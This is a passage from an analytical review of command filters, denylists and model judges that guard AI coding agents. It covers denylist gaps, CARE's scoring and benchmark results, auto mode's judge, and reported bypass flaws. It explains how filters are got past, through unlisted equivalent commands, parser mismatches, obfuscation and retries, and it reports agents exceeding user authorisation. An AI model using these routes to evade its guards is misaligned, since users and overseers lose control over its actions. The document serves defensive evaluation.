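| 0–99 | 936 | 130 | 563 | 1,629 |
| 100–999 | 57 | 4 | 8 | 69 |
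| 1,000 or more | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 573 | 1,709 |

Chen and Lin found 142 repositories for Codex and 1,253 for OpenCode, but tested only 136 lists for Codex and 573 for OpenCode. The description of the data set explains the cap for Claude Code but not these reductions. Because of the sampling, Claude Code accounts for about 95% of the repositories found but only 59% of the lists tested, so the combined percentages don't describe a random sample of all public denylists.

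The study left out other agents that use the same arrangement, such as GitHub's Copilot CLI, because users of those agents keep their denylists outside the project folder and don't publish them with the code. It also left out OpenClaw, whose makers were releasing a new version every day.

The abstract reports its main result as 69.0–98.6% of the denylists being fragile, but the body of the paper shows that this range comes from a separate percentage for each operation. Chen and Lin divided the number of lists that block an operation incompletely by the number that block it at all. A list that covers deletion but not copying counts only in the figure for deletion, and a list that covers both counts in both figures. The two ends of the range are therefore the lowest and highest of these percentages, not a margin of error for all 1,709 lists. The paper doesn't give the share of lists with a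 gap for at least one operation, which would be a different number.

More lists covered deletion than any other operation, probably because developers worry most about losing files. Gaps were common for every operation, though, and Chen and Lin observe that even a denylist built into Claude Code and maintained by its developers misses some commands.

For four of the seven operations, projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate of incomplete lists, but no group's rate fell below about 44.4% for any operation. The most popular group has only 11 lists, and fewer may cover a given operation, so one or two lists could change its rate considerably. For example, four incomplete lists out of nine would give a rate of 44.4%. The data therefore can't show whether well-known projects have better lists.

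The rate also stayed above 46.2% for every operation when Chen and Lin separated the lists by agent, and no agent had consistently lower rates. One product's rule format is therefore unlikely to have caused the result.

### Why better matching would not have helped

The gaps that Chen and Lin counted are missing rules. ShellSieve searched for a single program, used as its makers intended, that no rule on the list covered. A filter that parsed and canonicalised such a command perfectly would still have no rule to apply to it.

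This distinguishes the study from the one by Uetz and colleagues, who mostly looked for other ways to write a command that a rule already named. Better matching could remove many of those evasions. Actual products have both problems, since Li (2026) found in *ParseGap* that the checkers in eight coding agents also misjudge some commands, a source of error that Chen and Lin set aside.

A filter can close the measured gaps only if it has information about what each program can do. Somebody has to supply that information, either as more rules or as program descriptions like those SaSh and Caruca use.

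### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three possible explanations. Denylist writers may not know that certain commands exist. They may leave a command off the list because it has several uses and they want the agent to keep the harmless ones. Or a command's ability to perform an operation may be hard to guess from its apparent purpose. Chen and Lin accept the first two and reject the third, but the evidence for all three conclusions is weaker than it looks.

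To test whether lack of knowledge explains the gaps in denylists, Chen and Lin ranked commands from most to least common using the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of the software on Debian users' computers. They then fitted a curve to the probability that a command at a given rank is an unlisted equivalent. The probability rose for less common commands, most steeply for reading, writing and creating files. The paper contradicts itself on deletion, first reporting that popularity made essentially no difference and then that the probability rose for all seven operations. It also gives only the smallest *p*-value, about one in a million, which doesn't show that the trend was significant for each operation.

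The curve may also reflect which commands can perform an operation more than which ones authors have heard of. A command counts as an unlisted equivalent if at least one list omits it, and with so many lists, nearly any command that can perform the operation will be missing from one of them, however well known it is. A better test would take only commands that can perform the same operation, such as reading a file, and compare how often authors list the common ones and the obscure ones.

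For each command, Chen and Lin counted the lists that omit it and that it could get past. The median was 664 lists for the 35 commands that perform more than one of the seven operations, and 281 for the 109 commands that perform only one. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), with an effect size (Cliff's δ) of 0.30. This means that when one command is picked at random from each group, the multi-purpose command gets past more lists 30 percentage points more often than the single-purpose command does. The paper calls this effect "non-negligible", and it is small on the scale that the paper cites.

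Some of the difference would exist even if authors chose their rules without considering harmless uses. A command that can read, write and copy files has three chances to do something that a list blocks, while a command that only reads has one, so multi-purpose commands would get past more lists. The paper's conclusion that authors leave these commands out deliberately is plausible, but the count doesn't establish it, because nobody asked the authors.

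Chen and Lin tested whether denylist authors mainly miss commands whose relevant abilities are hidden. They ran ShellSieve again with only the TLDR pages as documentation. These are volunteer-written summaries of each command's most common uses. If hidden abilities were the main cause, unlisted equivalents should be more frequent among commands whose summaries don't mention the operation. They were less frequent. Overall, 40.1% of the commands whose summaries mention an operation were unlisted equivalents for it, compared with 5.7% of the others. For reading files, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%.

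Again, the comparison mixes what a command can do with whether denylist authors overlooked it. A command whose summary mentions reading files can almost certainly read them, but many of the other commands can't, so they could never count as equivalents. Chen and Lin also conclude that most of the missed commands have summaries that mention the operation. The percentages don't show that, because 15.3% of a large group can be more commands than 45.0% of a small one. The test does show that denylist authors miss many commands that a developer without expert knowledge could find by reading several hundred manual pages.

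### What it would take to complete a list

An author could try to fix a list by adding every command that ShellSieve found. Chen and Lin counted how many commands the incomplete lists would need for each operation.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
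| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Changing owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

These averages probably exclude lists that already blocked an operation fully, since such lists would need no additions and would bring the minimum for that operation to zero. Even the best of the incomplete lists needed 200 more commands to block reading. People who try to stop an agent from reading a file usually name a handful of programs and miss nearly all the rest. Lists meant to block permission changes are far easier to complete, needing three more commands on average.

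Closing every gap in a denylist would require adding 180 commands on average and 603 in the worst case. The figure of 603 probably includes some commands several times, once for each operation they perform, because the largest counts for the seven operations add up to 631. The counts also don't fit the analysis of multi-purpose commands, which covers only 144 commands in all, while closing the gaps for reading alone can require adding 222. One analysis may count programs and the other programs together with their arguments, or one may use only a subset. The paper doesn't reconcile the two, so its counts of missing commands are best treated as rough estimates.

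A script can add a few hundred rules, but those rules would also block programs the agent needs. Programs that search, compare, sort, compress or compile files all have to read them, and a coding agent uses such programs constantly. A list that banned every program able to read a file would protect the private file but leave the agent able to do very little. Chen and Lin didn't measure how much ordinary work a completed list would block, but a completed list for reading files would surely block most of it.

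A narrower rule blocks a program only when the command contains the private file's name. This allows ordinary uses of the program, but a command can read the file without naming it. For example, `grep -c milk *.md` reads every matching file in the folder. The rule's author has to choose between a rule that misses such commands and one that also blocks them when the folder contains nothing private.

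The list would also need new entries whenever the developer installed more software.

### How far the numbers reach

The result depends heavily on the inferred purposes. Suppose a developer denies recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it, but doesn't mind if the agent deletes single files. Chen and Lin's method could treat the rule as an attempt to prevent all deletion and count every other way to delete a file as a gap. Similarly, a developer might deny a command because it is slow or because the project uses a different tool. If that command also creates files, the method could count the list as failing to prevent file creation. The study doesn't show how many rules are like this, and each one could make the lists look worse than they are.

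Other features of the study make the denylists look better. A language model can propose only some of the commands that would work, so Chen and Lin describe their counts as a lower bound. Sandbox tests rule out proposals that don't work, so every reported command does perform the operation. The study leaves out network effects, such as an agent sending a file's contents to another computer, because testing them would have required simulated servers.

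The lower bound may be quite loose for some operations. An ordinary Linux system has several interpreters, and each can perform all seven operations when given a suitable program. Under the formal definition, a list that blocks an operation therefore has a gap unless it covers every interpreter on the computer. ShellSieve seems not to have counted all of these, since it reports an average of three missing commands for changing permissions. If it had, the 69.0% at the bottom of the range might have been considerably higher. So the count is a lower bound on the commands that can perform an operation, but not necessarily on the number of developers whose lists fail to do what they wanted.

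All the tests ran on a Debian 13.5 system with standard tools. A Mac or a stripped-down container has a different set of programs. The general finding probably applies to any computer with a normal set of tools, but the exact counts won't.

Chen and Lin conclude that an incomplete list gives no effective protection. This is true against the attacker they assume, who controls the command and knows the list. But an honest mistake usually involves a common command, which people who write denylists tend to include, so a denylist with 217 missing commands could still stop most accidental attempts to read a private file. The study does not measure how often it would. The 98.6% figure is the share of lists with a gap, not the share of dangerous commands that get through.

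A command that the denylist misses may still be stopped. In the three-way check, it may go to a reviewer, though users approve most requests and a model judge can be wrong. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox and by default allows nearly everything inside the project folder. OpenCode therefore usually runs an unlisted command without asking. In Codex, the sandbox may still limit what the command can reach.

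OpenCode applies the last rule that matches a command, so a later allow rule can cancel a deny rule. Chen and Lin's definition of a denylist doesn't account for this, so some of the 573 OpenCode lists may block even fewer commands than Chen and Lin assume. But OpenCode also combines a project's rules with the user's own, which could block some of the commands that the project's rules miss.

The spread from 69.0% to 98.6% comes from differences in the operation that a list tries to block. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, makes the small error of attributing it to the "bypass class", as if some kinds of evasion worked better than others. Rashidi also contrasts the study with work that tests defences only against attacks the researchers invented. Chen and Lin's lists are real, but a language model proposed the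 commands that got past them, and the study contains no observed attacks.

Rashidi points out that none of the surveyed papers proposing sandboxes or access controls for agents had tested its defence against the commands that ShellSieve found. Rashidi suggests that these commands would make a convenient test set, since each has a confirmed effect and a list of real rules that fail to stop it.

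## Controlled comparisons of filters, parsers and model judges

Researchers measure detection and false-positive rates by running several filters on the same commands, each labelled dangerous or safe in advance. Liu and colleagues published one of the most detailed such comparisons in July 2026, when they introduced CARE, the filter that returns ALLOW, WARN or DENY.

### How CARE reaches a verdict

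CARE first canonicalises the command. It unwraps commands that one shell passes to another, simplifies quotation marks, decodes some encoded text and undoes a few common disguises. It makes a single pass without running anything, and keeps the original text so that later steps can check both versions.

A parser then turns the result into a tree, and CARE gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

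- **Command.** CARE sorts about 250 program names into nine classes. Programs that only read, such as `ls`, score 0, network transfers score 0.40 and the most destructive commands score 1. A program that isn't on the list scores 0.35.
- **Path.** This score depends on which files the command names and whether it reads or writes them. Reading an ordinary system settings file scores 0.10, while writing to it scores 0.70.
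- **Pattern.** CARE compares the command with 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques and misused programs.
- **Structure.** Sending one program's output to another usually scores 0.05, but sending it to an interpreter scores 1.

CARE scores each shell command as 0.3 × command + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure. It allows commands that score below 0.15, refuses those that score 0.35 or more, and warns about those in between. If the parser fails on a command that contains high-risk words, CARE refuses it.

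A model judge handles the warnings, unless the evidence is already strong enough for a refusal, as when a command writes to a protected file. The judge is Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. It receives the command and CARE's evidence, with instructions to answer "dangerous" if unsure.

One of the paper's examples uses `rsync`, a program that copies files between computers, to send a finished build to a server. The command scores 0.40 as a network transfer and 0.75 for matching a rule about transfers, and its other two scores are zero. The total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for refusal. The model judge labeled the command "safe", so it ran.

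### Results on 549 commands

The main test has 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of simulated attacks, and most of the safe ones from NL2Bash, a collection of commands paired with English descriptions. The team tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands and kept variants of the same template in the same set, so the test wouldn't contain near copies of the tuning commands.

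| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a four-layer set of rules | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50 ms |
| Model judge on every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17 ms |
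| CARE without its judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE stopped 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and only 3 of the 329 safe ones. Granite Guardian stopped 14 more dangerous commands but almost half of the safe ones. The regular expressions stopped no safe commands but missed more than four in five dangerous ones.

CARE's judge contributed little here, changing the verdict on only three of the 23 commands it reviewed, all harmless uses of `rsync`. Those changes halved the false-positive rate, but three commands are too few for the difference to be statistically significant. By a standard formula, 3 errors in 329 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2.6% on similar commands.

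The team also measured how false positives affected the agent's success on 300 harmless tasks that each required a shell command. Without a filter, the agent solved 57.33% of them. It solved 57.00% with CARE, 50.00% with a model judge checking every command and 36.67% with Granite Guardian.

### Which components mattered

Liu and colleagues removed one source of evidence at a time from the version of CARE without a judge.

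| Removed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Parser and structure | 73.18% | 1.82% |
| Patterns | 60.91% | 0.30% |
| Paths | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| Command classes | 42.27% | 1.82% |

The list of what each program does mattered most. Without it, CARE would have missed 74 more of the 220 dangerous commands. The parser mattered least, with a difference of only six commands, probably because the program's name and the files it touches reveal most of the danger in this test. This fits Chen and Lin's finding that denylists mainly lack information about programs, which better parsing can't supply.

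Liu and colleagues never removed the canonicalisation step, so their results don't show how much it helps. Yang (2026) measured this in *AgentTrust*, using a filter with 170 rules and nine ways to rewrite disguised commands as plain ones. On 300 test actions, few of them disguised, turning off the rewriting made no difference. Another 630 actions included about 95 that were disguised and 344 that were dangerous. The filter missed 22 of the dangerous actions (6.4%) with rewriting on and 54 (15.7%) with it off.

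The 6.4% is probably too low for new commands, because Yang added rules after seeing what the filter missed in this set. The gap between the two settings is better evidence, since both used the same rules. The size of the gap depends on how many of the dangerous commands are disguised.

### A hundred dangerous commands in ten thousand

Almost 40% of the commands in the main test are dangerous, a far higher share than an agent normally issues. Liu and colleagues therefore apply CARE's rates to a case where 1% of commands are dangerous. The table extends their calculation to other methods, using 10,000 commands of which 100 are dangerous.

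| Method | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| Model judge on every command | 67 | 33 | about 1,110 |
| Granite Guardian | 82 | 18 | about 4,540 |
| CARE | 76 | 24 | about 90 |
| CARE without its judge | 76 | 24 | about 180 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.10 | 97 | 3 | about 2,290 |

In the last row, CARE stops every command that scores at least 0.10 instead of 0.15. It catches 21 more dangerous commands and stops about 2,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 100 for each extra catch. The lower threshold is worth it only if missing a dangerous command is more than about 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If CARE prompts the user each time instead of stopping the command, 96% of the prompts will be about harmless commands.

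The scoring formula may explain why such a small change has such a large effect. A program that isn't on CARE's list adds 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the total, and a network transfer adds 0.12. Either amount alone falls between the two thresholds. At the default threshold, CARE therefore allows an unlisted program if nothing else about the command looks risky, just as a denylist allows programs its author didn't think of.

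Actual products show the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Li ran the checkers from eight coding agents on 968 commands that break a read-only policy and 161 that obey it. Three of the checkers let through 1% to 2.5% of the forbidden commands but held up 11% to 23% of the permitted ones. The other five let through 4% to 46% of the forbidden commands and held up less than 4% of the permitted ones.

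The cautious checkers did worse on a set of 55 commands in which a permitted program did something the policy forbids. They let through 16%, 36% and 71% of them. An early version of Li's own filter also allowed 32 of the 55, until Li added descriptions of what each program's options do.

### Commands from other sources

Liu and colleagues also tested CARE on three collections that differ from the main set. The first came from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary programs that people can misuse, and included only programs set aside when CARE's rules were written. The second came from Exploit-DB, an archive of code that demonstrates known security flaws. The third contained 50 dangerous commands, each disguised in five ways.

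The paper reports F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of stopped commands that are dangerous. Each collection was paired with an equal number of safe commands, so the detection rates below can be calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Method | GTFOBins: detected / false positives | Disguised: detected / false positives | Exploit-DB: detected / false positives |
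|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 35% / 0% | 39% / 0.4% | 70% / 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65% / 5.8% | 88% / 4.4% | 56% / 6.5% |
| Model judge on every command | 88% / 23% | 98% / 25% | 72% / 22% |
| CARE | 59% / 13% | 89% / 12% | 54% / 8.1% |

On Exploit-DB, the regular expressions had the best F1, 81.52% against 66.33% for CARE. They caught 70% of the dangerous commands there, compared with 17% in the main test. Liu and colleagues explain that this kind of code repeats a few stock phrases that keyword matching easily catches. A short pattern list can therefore rank best or nearly worst, depending on where the dangerous commands come from.

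CARE did well on disguised commands, with an F1 of 88.62%, but the paper's table shows Llama Guard 3 higher, at 91.70%. One passage in the paper agrees with the table, while another says CARE had the highest F1. CARE's detection rate on this set also differs slightly within the paper. It is 88.8% when calculated from its F1 score and 90.8% when averaged across the types of disguise.

CARE's false-positive rate was about 9 to 14 times as high as in the main test, partly because the safe commands were harder to classify. Of the 547 safe commands in the pool, the team chose 170 because they contain words that look dangerous, such as the `rm` in a command that deletes temporary files. At these rates, CARE would stop between 800 and 1,300 of the 9,900 harmless commands in the earlier example, up from 90.

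### When the judge can only say yes

For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B prompts that asked for harmful actions and collected 600 of the commands it wrote. They ran the commands in a sandbox and, for each filter, measured the share that both got past it and ran successfully. They call this share the rate of realised harm.

| Method | Commands refused | Realised harm |
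|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 74.83% |
| 22 regular expressions | 8.17% | 72.67% |
| CARE | 38.67% | 52.50% |
| Model judge on every command | 42.67% | 51.33% |
| CARE without its judge | 54.00% | 37.33% |
| Granite Guardian | 71.83% | 26.33% |

The regular expressions blocked 49 commands, but the number of successful commands fell by only 13, because most of the blocked commands would have failed anyway.

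In this test, adding the judge made CARE worse at preventing harm. Commands reach the judge only if CARE would otherwise stop them, so the judge can release a command but cannot stop one that CARE has allowed. It released 92 commands, and the number of harmful commands that succeeded rose by 91. In the main test, it released three commands, all harmless.

Liu and colleagues think the judge may have been too lenient because the same model wrote the commands, so it could have classified their phrasing as ordinary. They didn't test this with a different model as the judge. They recommend the version without a judge to users who care more about preventing harm than avoiding false alarms.

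Yang tried the opposite arrangement, in which the judge reviews everything the rules don't block and can only make the verdict stricter. On the 300 actions, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8% and false positives rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. On the 630, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and false positives rose from 2.1% to 4.8%.

Auto mode in Claude Code uses the same arrangement as CARE. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions and can clear them. In tests by Anthropic, the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

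A second check can reduce both kinds of error only if it can overturn both approvals and rejections. Otherwise the designer has to choose which error to reduce, and the quality of the judge determines how much the other one grows.

### How much a judge's score depends on the test

NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for putting limits on language models, had a false-positive rate of 7.60% in the study by Liu and colleagues and 96.2% in Yang's. The two studies used different commands, models and instructions. Instructions seem to matter a lot, because Yang's plain model judge used the same underlying model as NeMo Guardrails on the same 300 actions and wrongly stopped only 7.5% of the safe ones.

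That plain judge also missed fewer dangerous actions than Yang's rules (2.3% against 5.4%), though the rules were much faster and had fewer false positives. The paper's text describes the rules as better than the judge "on every dimension", which its table contradicts.

Results for auto mode vary just as widely. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which resources the agent could change or how far it could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because it doesn't send file edits inside the project to the judge, and agents often made unauthorised changes that way. Even among the 160 actions the judge did see, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and stopped 31.9% of the authorised ones.

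Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually difficult cases. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

For many users, the alternative to a model judge is to review commands themselves. Anthropic compared the two in a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode, the model judge, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many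 harmless ones the testers or auto mode would have stopped.

### Labels without context

All these rates depend on labels, and a label based only on the command can be questionable. In the CARE test, a command that empties a computer's log folder is labeled dangerous because it comes from a library of simulated attacks. A command that deletes temporary files is labeled safe because it comes from a collection of everyday tasks. But an administrator may want to empty the logs, and a user may need the temporary files. CARE isn't given the user's request, so the test measures how well CARE identifies commands that are usually dangerous, not commands the user didn't want.

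Other tests keep the action fixed and change the circumstances. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests safety filters on four versions of each operation, which differ in what the user has authorised. Anthropic found that a judge given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages fixed much of this, but the judge then missed more dangerous actions.

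Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, varied the files that a command runs. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool, so, as with `make test`, the command's text is the same whether or not running it does damage.

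They also tested CARE, which they hadn't built. The agent caused harm in 71.6% of the tasks with a hidden danger when it had no filter and in 69.6% with CARE, a difference of two tasks. CARE helped more on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which more of the danger is visible in the command, reducing harm from 19.7% to 15.0%. Auto mode had similar results, with harm in 62.7% of the tasks with a hidden danger and 14.8% of those from SABER.

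Wu and colleagues then gave one model judge different amounts of information about the tasks with a hidden danger and their harmless twins.

| What the judge saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the effects observed in a sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

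Showing the judge more of the conversation made it more likely to block both the harmful and harmless versions of a command. Adding a model's prediction of the command's effects prevented more harm, but the judge still blocked most of the harmless versions. The judge could distinguish the two only when it received a report of what the command did in a sandbox trial run.

### Fixed tests, adaptive attackers and home advantage

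A real attacker could change a command after seeing it refused, but Liu and colleagues collected their 600 harmful commands before applying any filter, so their test didn't include this. The team has published CARE's code and rules, which an attacker could use to look for commands like the 53 that it missed in the main test. Trying again might also work. If each new attempt had an independent 24% chance of getting through, about three attackers in four would succeed within five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a careful attacker would do better by learning from each refusal.

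Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the model judge in Anthropic's auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the missed attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the judge. Anthropic reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set it had never seen. The improvement on the unseen set suggests that Anthropic didn't just fix the examples it was given. But the unseen attacks weren't created in response to the stronger judge, so they don't show how well it would detect attacks that were.

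Most of these numbers also come from people testing their own systems. The CARE study compared 139 rules and a list of 250 programs with just 22 regular expressions, and two of the rival filters were the team's reconstructions of published designs. The safety classifiers from IBM and Meta were built to judge text, not shell commands. The model judge was small, so its 67.27% detection rate is weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

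The test commands may also have favoured CARE's rules. Ninety-two of the rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and 137 of the 220 dangerous commands in the main test simulate techniques from the same catalogue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap is possible and added the three other collections for that reason. CARE's detection rates of 59% on GTFOBins and 54% on Exploit-DB are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar commands than its 76% in the main test.

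Li also compared a filter Li built with alternatives, using ten models as the agent. Attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 trials without a filter, 56 with one product's pattern rules, 6 with a model judge and none with Li's filter, which accepts only a restricted part of Bash and known uses of known programs. But the agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with Li's filter, down from 93 without a filter. Most of the lost tasks involved smaller models that were worse at finding another way to write a refused command.

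## What makers of deployed agents have reported and changed

Companies that ship coding agents face the same trade-off between missing dangerous commands and leaving work unfinished, and their customers can turn off a filter that gets in the way. These companies now document the limits of command rules fairly openly, and most have shifted part of the protection to a model judge or a sandbox.

### What the documentation promises

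Claude Code enforces deny rules in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks, but a rule blocks only commands that match its pattern. Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to restrict a download program to one website can fail to match the same request written differently.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* seems to promise more, because it recommends a deny rule for "a hard guarantee". A user can instead tell the agent not to publish any code before a review, and auto mode's judge will block attempts to do so, but that instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The two pages are consistent only if the guarantee is that the rule won't be lost, not that it will match every command with the same effect.

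Microsoft says its rules for Visual Studio Code can fail because the parser may miss commands inside a longer one, the detection of file writes is limited, and obfuscated commands can evade the patterns. In sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot agent, Visual Studio Code can also approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it checks the user's rules, so a rule that requires approval may never produce a prompt. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the "Manual permissions" setting doesn't prompt for every action.

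Tyriar, a developer of the editor, stated the assumption behind these rules more bluntly in *Explicitly call out somewhere the limitations of terminal auto approve*, a request for clearer documentation: "the agent's output is trusted as not being malicious". On that assumption, the rules protect against accidents, and users need other ways to keep planted instructions away from the agent.

OpenAI labels Codex's rules experimental. A rule can include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when it loads the rule. These tests catch a badly written rule but not a missing one. By default, commands in Codex have no network access and can write only in the project folder and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A missing rule therefore usually does less harm in Codex than in a product without an operating-system sandbox, such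 as OpenCode.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, no longer offers a denylist mode. Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that the editor's model judge can be wrong in either direction. In June 2026 the company revised its security pages to describe both the judge and the allowlists as best-effort protections, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. *Sandboxing*, from the editor Zed, similarly calls permission rules "of limited use" once an agent tries to run a complicated script.

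These statements are good evidence that the limits are real, because a company does not gain customers by admitting that its filter is weak. But a disclaimer also protects the company that writes it, and none of these disclaimers gives a failure rate for the rules.

### What approval rates show

The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin used comes from Anthropic's March 2026 account of how it built auto mode. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either number, so the rise could reflect less careful users, different users or an agent that proposes fewer bad commands.

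Approving most requests may also be correct. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review, OpenAI's model judge for Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's approvals, so most of those requests were probably harmless.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. They also found one configuration file that always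 allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with protections off.

If a filter interrupts users over too many harmless commands, some of them add a rule that lets almost everything through, and the filter can then catch fewer harmful commands than a more permissive one would have.

### How auto mode divides the work

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's own rules, except the broad ones that auto mode suspends. It then allows read-only actions and edits to most files in the project folder. Everything else goes to the judge. Changes to certain protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, also go to the judge, even if the user has a rule that allows them.

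The judge receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations to keep them from persuading the judge to approve an action. It also withholds what the agent's tools return, since a file or web page could contain instructions aimed at the judge. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

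Anthropic tells the judge to assess what an action would do, however it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge can examine the script, because writing it was one of the agent's actions. For `make test` in an existing project, the judge would normally have only the command, because it doesn't see the contents of files that the agent only reads.

Cursor made the opposite choice. Its judge can search and read files on the user's computer, including a script that a command is about to run. This provides some information that the command's text lacks, but also exposes the judge to text that a stranger may have written.

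| Setting | Runs without the judge | Goes to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Actions that narrow rules allow, reads, most edits in the project | Everything else, unless a rule refuses it or asks the user |
| Codex, Auto-review | Actions inside the sandbox, commands that a rule allows | Requests that need approval, such as leaving the sandbox |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Commands on the allowlist, commands inside the sandbox | Commands that can't use the sandbox |

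Visual Studio Code has a similar setting, Assisted permissions, in which a judge assesses each tool call and the user decides on any it doesn't approve.

Anthropic has gradually given its judge more information about the computer. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code runs `git status` to check for such changes and tells the judge whether there are any. Since version 2.1.205, the judge also blocks certain forced deletions if the folder's name is in a variable whose value is not visible to it. The agent can then retry with the variable replaced by the actual name, as the shell would have done, so that the judge can check it.

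Claude Code also has a fixed check for commands that delete critical places, such as the whole disk or the user's home folder, and for commands that delete everything in a folder named by a variable, as in the Steam updater. No allow rule can approve these commands. In auto mode, they go to the judge.

Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments when it introduced the feature (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Its current documentation does not list isolation as a requirement and describes a sandbox or container as an additional layer, but still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

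### Two kinds of reported failure

In July 2025, Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor would retire its denylist in version 1.3 after the security company Backslash found four ways around it. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 open-source agents and found that the filters of 10 could fail, mainly because Bash ran something different from the text the filters had checked.

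*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article, describes five more advisories about agents and the software for building them, which appeared between 13 and 16 October 2026. Only two concern filters that approve commands. Mistral Vibe could automatically approve a command with a hidden part that its parser didn't recognise as code (CVE-2026-109429). Roo Code could approve a forbidden command because a faulty pattern altered the text before the check (CVE-2026-110202).

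The flaw in Roo Code's filter is a coding mistake that a corrected pattern would fix. But the developers archived the project in May 2026, so no fix is coming, although people can still install and use Roo Code.

The Mistral Vibe flaw is one case of a broader problem, in which a filter interprets a command differently from the shell that runs it. Mistral's filter differed from Bash in this way even though it already used a parser. Mistral fixed the flaw in version 2.25.4, released on 12 September, but the parser and Bash may still interpret other commands differently.

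Once somebody reports a mismatch between how a filter reads a command and what the command does, a programmer can almost always fix it. The cause remains, though, because the filter still has to predict what another program will do with the text. Anthropic has continued to add checks to Claude Code. Its documentation lists one on the files from which a command takes its input (version 2.1.257), one on the files that `tee` writes (2.1.269), and one on certain options of `ps`, which lists running programs (2.1.290). The documentation doesn't link these additions to attacks, and some may simply have been improvements.

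### From patterns to layers

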